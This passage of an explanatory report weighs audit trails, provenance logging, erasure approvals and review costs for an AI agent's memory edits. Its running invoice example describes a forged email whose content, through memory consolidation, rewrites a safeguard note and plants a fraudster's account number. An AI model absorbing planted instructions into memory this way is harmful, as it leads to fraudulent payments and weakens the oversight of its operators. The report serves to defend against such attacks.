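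It is unsettled whether such a system must log memory edits. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logging must provide a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes that logs must serve under the article: helping to identify risks or substantial modifications, supporting monitoring after the product is on the market, and letting the organisations that use the system monitor its operation.

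An edit like the rewrite of A fits the first and third purposes well, because it removes a safeguard and changes what the agent does next. A provider could reply that updating notes is part of the agent's ordinary operation, and that a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls is enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient for high-risk work shared between people and AI, since many serious failures come from unclear roles, delegation and oversight. The log might include the call that saved A2 but not show that A2 replaced a user's rule. Until standards or regulators settle the question, a provider of a high-risk system would be wise to treat records of memory edits as logs and keep them for six months.

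### Who should be able to erase

Any function that removes text from the history can also remove evidence. A finance employee whose careless instruction led to the deletion of D could redact the old version and claim it was for privacy. The fraudster could write again, pose as an Acme employee, and ask the company to erase his personal data. If the agent handled such requests itself, it would destroy the email, C and everything derived from them, and with LinEra nobody could restore them.

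The agent and the consolidation pass should therefore have no permission to redact or to destroy keys. Two people should approve each erasure, one responsible for data protection and one for audits or investigations, and neither should have made or reviewed the edits involved. They first need to confirm who is asking, using contact details the company already has, and check whether the entry or anything derived from it is part of an open dispute. If it is, they can keep a sealed copy of what the case requires, such as the account number and the email's headers, where neither the agent nor the finance team can read it.

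The audit trail should record the time of each erasure, who approved it, the legal ground and the identifiers of the affected entries, but not the erased text. If the company sends its latest hash to its accountants after every erasure, it can't later hide the erasure. An auditor who finds twelve redactions in the week after a fraud can at least ask about them.

Checking a request takes time, and the agent shouldn't keep reading about Dana's operation in the meantime. The company can withdraw the entry and everything derived from it on the day she asks, then destroy the text once both people have approved.

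## What an audit trail costs and how much of one to keep

Having people read records of memory edits costs much more than keeping the records. For illustration, suppose the invoice agent's company runs one consolidation pass a week, which reads 100 transcripts of 100,000 tokens each and makes 200 edits. Suppose also that a model costs $3 per million tokens it reads and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. A team would need to replace these round numbers with its own.

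### Storage

Anthropic caps each memory at 100 kB, so 2,000 full memories take up 200 MB, and a year of weekly snapshots takes up 52 × 200 MB = 10.4 GB. Under the newer limit of 10,000 memories, a full set takes up 1 GB and a year of weekly snapshots takes up 52 GB.

Most of each snapshot repeats the previous one. noWorkflow, a recorder for Python scripts, names each saved file after a hash of its contents, so it stores identical files only once (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, *noWorkflow*, 2017). If the weekly pass changes at most 200 full-size memories, a year of snapshots stored this way takes at most 200 MB for the first and 20 MB for each of the other 51, or about 1.2 GB in total.

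The record of an edit can be much longer than the memory itself. The memory entries in the invoice example are all under 100 characters, but a record with eleven fields might take 2 kB. At 200 edits a week, the records would take up about 21 MB a year.

PASS, an early system that recorded the history of every file on a computer, had a similar imbalance. *Provenance-Aware Storage Systems* (Muniswamy-Reddy, Holland and colleagues, 2006) reports that building the Linux kernel produced 399 MB of files, and that provenance added 44 MB, or 11%. After the researchers added a comment to 8,310 files and built the kernel again, the provenance grew to 61 MB, because PASS wrote as many records for a small change as for a large one.

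PASS never deleted provenance, a policy its designers called "not viable in the long-term". They suggested erasing a deleted file's history if no other file descended from it. In a memory store, that rule would erase the tombstone for D, which has no descendants. The audit trail grows by only 21 MB a year, so a team can keep the tombstone.

### Delay on each write

Ouyang and Hou timed MemLineage's operations on a single processor core. The times are in microseconds (µs), or millionths of a second.

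| Operation | Median time |
| --- | --- |
| Write an entry, including its signature and log record | 214 µs |
| Verify one stored entry | 82 µs |
| Verify and label eight retrieved entries | 718 µs |
| Work out a trust label from eight parents | 1 µs |
| Check one proposed action against the policy | 0.7 µs |

At this speed, the week's 200 writes take 0.04 seconds in total. Ouyang and Hou put a typical model reply at 0.1 to 1 second, so nobody would notice the delay.

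One proposal is to sign entries in batches to save time, but signing takes only 27 of the 214 µs, so this would save at most 13%. Most of the remaining time goes to bookkeeping, such as creating identifiers and storing the entry.

Proving that an entry is in the log could become slow as the log grows. Producing a proof took 16 µs with 16 entries in the log and 299 µs with 256. The time rose 18-fold, but logarithmic growth, which is Ouyang and Hou's explanation, would only have doubled it. If the time keeps rising in proportion to the number of entries, a proof from a log of a million would take over a second. This would matter for a large shared log but not for a company that makes 10,400 edits a year.

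### Recording everything the computer does

To catch edits made outside the memory interface, a team could record every file access on the agent's computer, as PASS did. CamFlow, presented in *Practical Whole-System Provenance Capture* (2017), does the same for Linux machines in the cloud. In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) tested a newer method that runs small monitoring programs inside the Linux kernel.

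| Method | Overhead on ordinary work | Highest overhead in these tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PASS, 2006 | 1.65% on a biologist's protein comparison, 10.5% on building Linux | 232% on creating 2,500 small files |
| CamFlow, 2017 | 2% on building Linux, 11% on a simulated mail server, up to 22% on database operations | 100% on looking up a file's details, from 0.39 to 0.78 µs |
| Kernel monitoring programs, 2026 | 0.76% to 1.66% on network requests and starting programs | 9.10% on creating files |

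The figures aren't directly comparable because some measure total time, some processor time and some lost throughput. PASS also ran on a 500 MHz computer. The 2026 figures cover only recording each attempt, and finding out whether the system allowed it adds further overhead.

Overheads can be much higher. *Are we there yet?* (2023) tested three widely used security recorders, which added up to 821% overhead to a web server on single-core machines. The overhead should be much lower for a consolidation pass, because it spends most of its time waiting for a model. In *ProvLight* (2023), three tools for recording workflow steps on cloud servers added 0.24% to 1.71% to half-second tasks, but only 0.11% to 0.26% to five-second tasks.

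There is no comparable figure for noWorkflow. Murta and colleagues (2014) report only that preliminary tests showed its overhead was "not burdensome". They also had to limit what the tool recorded, because one simple script made 156,086 function calls.

Even a record of everything the computer does doesn't show that E came from B and C, and a program can make that record inaccurate. According to Houssel and colleagues, 69% of Linux system calls (a program's requests to the kernel) refer to data that the program can change after the monitor has read it, so a log could show one file name while the kernel opens another. For most teams, it makes more sense to keep a log at the memory interface and check it against snapshots.

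### Model calls and replays

MemLineage's timings leave out the most expensive part of attribution, the extra model call that judges which sources influenced an entry. At its limit of 40,000 characters, the judge reads about 10,000 tokens per entry. At 200 edits a week, that comes to 2 million tokens, or $6. A checker that reads a similar amount of evidence to see whether the sources support each entry would add another $6 a week. A smaller model would cost less.

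Reading every transcript once takes 10 million tokens, which costs $30. Anthropic bills dreams at its standard token rates and says the cost rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. Each dream's job record gives the exact number of tokens used, so a team can soon replace these estimates with actual figures.

Every replay costs as much as the original pass. The source-removal test for the invoice pass used four sets of inputs with 20 runs each, and those 80 runs at $30 each would cost $2,400. Few teams would do that every week, but it could be worthwhile after a fraud. Saving the transcripts for a replay takes only about 40 MB a week.

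If a team's own software merges notes in small groups, the team can replay just the model call that wrote E. If that call uses 10,000 tokens, 80 runs would cost $2.40. This tests how the model handles that group of notes, but not whether another call would have picked up the fraudster's account number from a transcript.

### Reviewers' time

Reviewing all 200 edits at two minutes each takes 6.7 hours and costs $400 a week, more than 13 times the cost of the pass. If a program selects the 30 riskiest edits, reviewing only those takes one hour and costs $60.

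The two-minute figure is an assumption, since no published study seems to have timed people reviewing memory edits. Some edits will take much longer, especially if the reviewer has to call a supplier. At five minutes each, the 30 risky edits would take 2.5 hours.

A review is worth the money if it prevents enough losses. Suppose each bad edit would lead to an $8,000 fraudulent payment, and reviewers catch 80% of bad edits, as in the better group of the invented trial. Reviewing a bad edit then saves 0.8 × $8,000 = $6,400 on average. At two minutes each, reviewing the 30 riskiest edits costs $3,120 a year, which pays for itself if reviewers see a bad edit about once every two years.

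Reviewing the other 170 would cost another $17,680 a year. That would be worthwhile only if they included nearly three such edits a year, which would mean the program was selecting the wrong edits. Reading a few of them at random is a cheap way to check the program's selections, although a small sample will usually miss a rare bad edit.

### The privacy cost of keeping transcripts

Storing transcripts costs so little that a team has almost no financial reason to delete them, but keeping them creates a privacy risk. After a year of weekly passes, the company would have 5,200 transcripts containing suppliers' bank details, customers' names and messages about Dana's operation. A thief who got into the archive would learn far more than the memory store contains.

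Anthropic's Managed Agents service qualifies for zero data retention, an arrangement that limits what the provider stores, only if the customer hosts it. The service isn't eligible for use under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, so a clinic that wanted an audited memory for patient notes would need a different set-up.

A team can keep less without losing every source. For each edit, it could save the passages that the pass cited and a hash of the whole transcript, then delete the transcript after 90 days. This would leave about 1,300 transcripts in the archive at any time. The hash would let the team verify a copy that turned up later. But after 90 days, nobody could search the transcript for evidence the pass had missed, replay the pass in full or look for the origin of F. Any legal minimum for keeping logs would also limit what the team could delete.

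Provenance can be more sensitive than the entry it describes. Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues give the example of a performance review, which the employee may read but whose contributors must stay hidden from the employee. Their first version of PASS had no such protection. A memory store therefore needs separate permissions for reading entries and reading their sources.

### Three levels of audit trail

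A team can choose between three levels of audit trail. Each level in this table includes everything in the one above it. The costs use the invented prices and exclude the pass itself.

| Level | What it adds | Weekly cost | What it shows about E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Versions only | Old and new text, time, and who made each change | Close to nothing | E appeared when B and C disappeared, and which session did it |
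| Versions with sources and automatic checks | Source links, trust labels, and flags from programs and models | About $12, plus time spent on flagged edits | E descends from an outside email and may go beyond its sources |
| Signed logs with human approval | Signatures, a hash held by an outsider, and approval before the agent uses the new store | About $72 for 30 reviewed edits, or $412 for all 200 | Who approved E, and whether anyone has changed the record since |

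A company may have good reasons to choose a lighter trail. If its payment system blocks any invoice over $5,000 without Dana's approval, losing A from memory can't let an $8,000 payment through. Requiring someone to call the supplier whenever bank details change would also have stopped the fraud, and it works even if the false account arrives in a new email and never enters memory. An hour of those calls may prevent more losses than an hour of reading edits. A lighter trail also exposes less personal data and has fewer parts that can fail, as IBM's provenance fields did.

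The main reason to keep a fuller trail is that a team can't go back and record something it missed. On 20 May nobody knew that the email was forged, and E and F looked like ordinary notes. Without source links, which cost $6 a week, the company might never find out where F came from. Payment controls also don't cover other uses of a bad note, such as an employee asking the agent for Acme's account number and paying by hand. And if the company claims on its insurance, the insurer may not trust a log that the company could have altered.

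These arguments conflict mostly over reviewing and keeping transcripts. Recording the text and sources of each edit takes so few resources that most teams should do it, even if they expect to read few of the records.

The main exception is an agent that keeps personal notes. If it stores recipes and appointments for one person, a wrong note is a nuisance that its owner will probably notice and correct. Saved versions of the notes are enough, and a long archive of private conversations would do more harm than good. But if the owner later lets the agent pay bills, it will still have years of notes with no recorded sources. The owner should check any notes that mention payments before the agent pays anything.

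A coding agent shared by a team needs recorded sources and automatic checks for its memory. Several people rely on its notes, so a note such as "skip the security tests" could affect everyone's work. The team's usual code review and tests catch some of the resulting mistakes, so people don't need to approve every memory edit, but they should still approve changes to shared rules. If the agent can release software to customers without a person's involvement, it needs the same protection as an agent that makes payments.

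An agent that can make payments needs signed logs and human approval, but only for entries that could affect a payment. Its notes on how suppliers format invoices can have a lighter trail. Anthropic allows up to eight memory stores per session and recommends separate stores for material with different owners or access rules. The company could keep A, D and its confirmed bank details in a small store that the agent can read but not change, and leave that store out of dreams. No pass could then rewrite A or delete D, and a person would only have to review the few changes that staff make. The agent could still write something like A2 in its ordinary store, so the payment system should also enforce the $5,000 limit.
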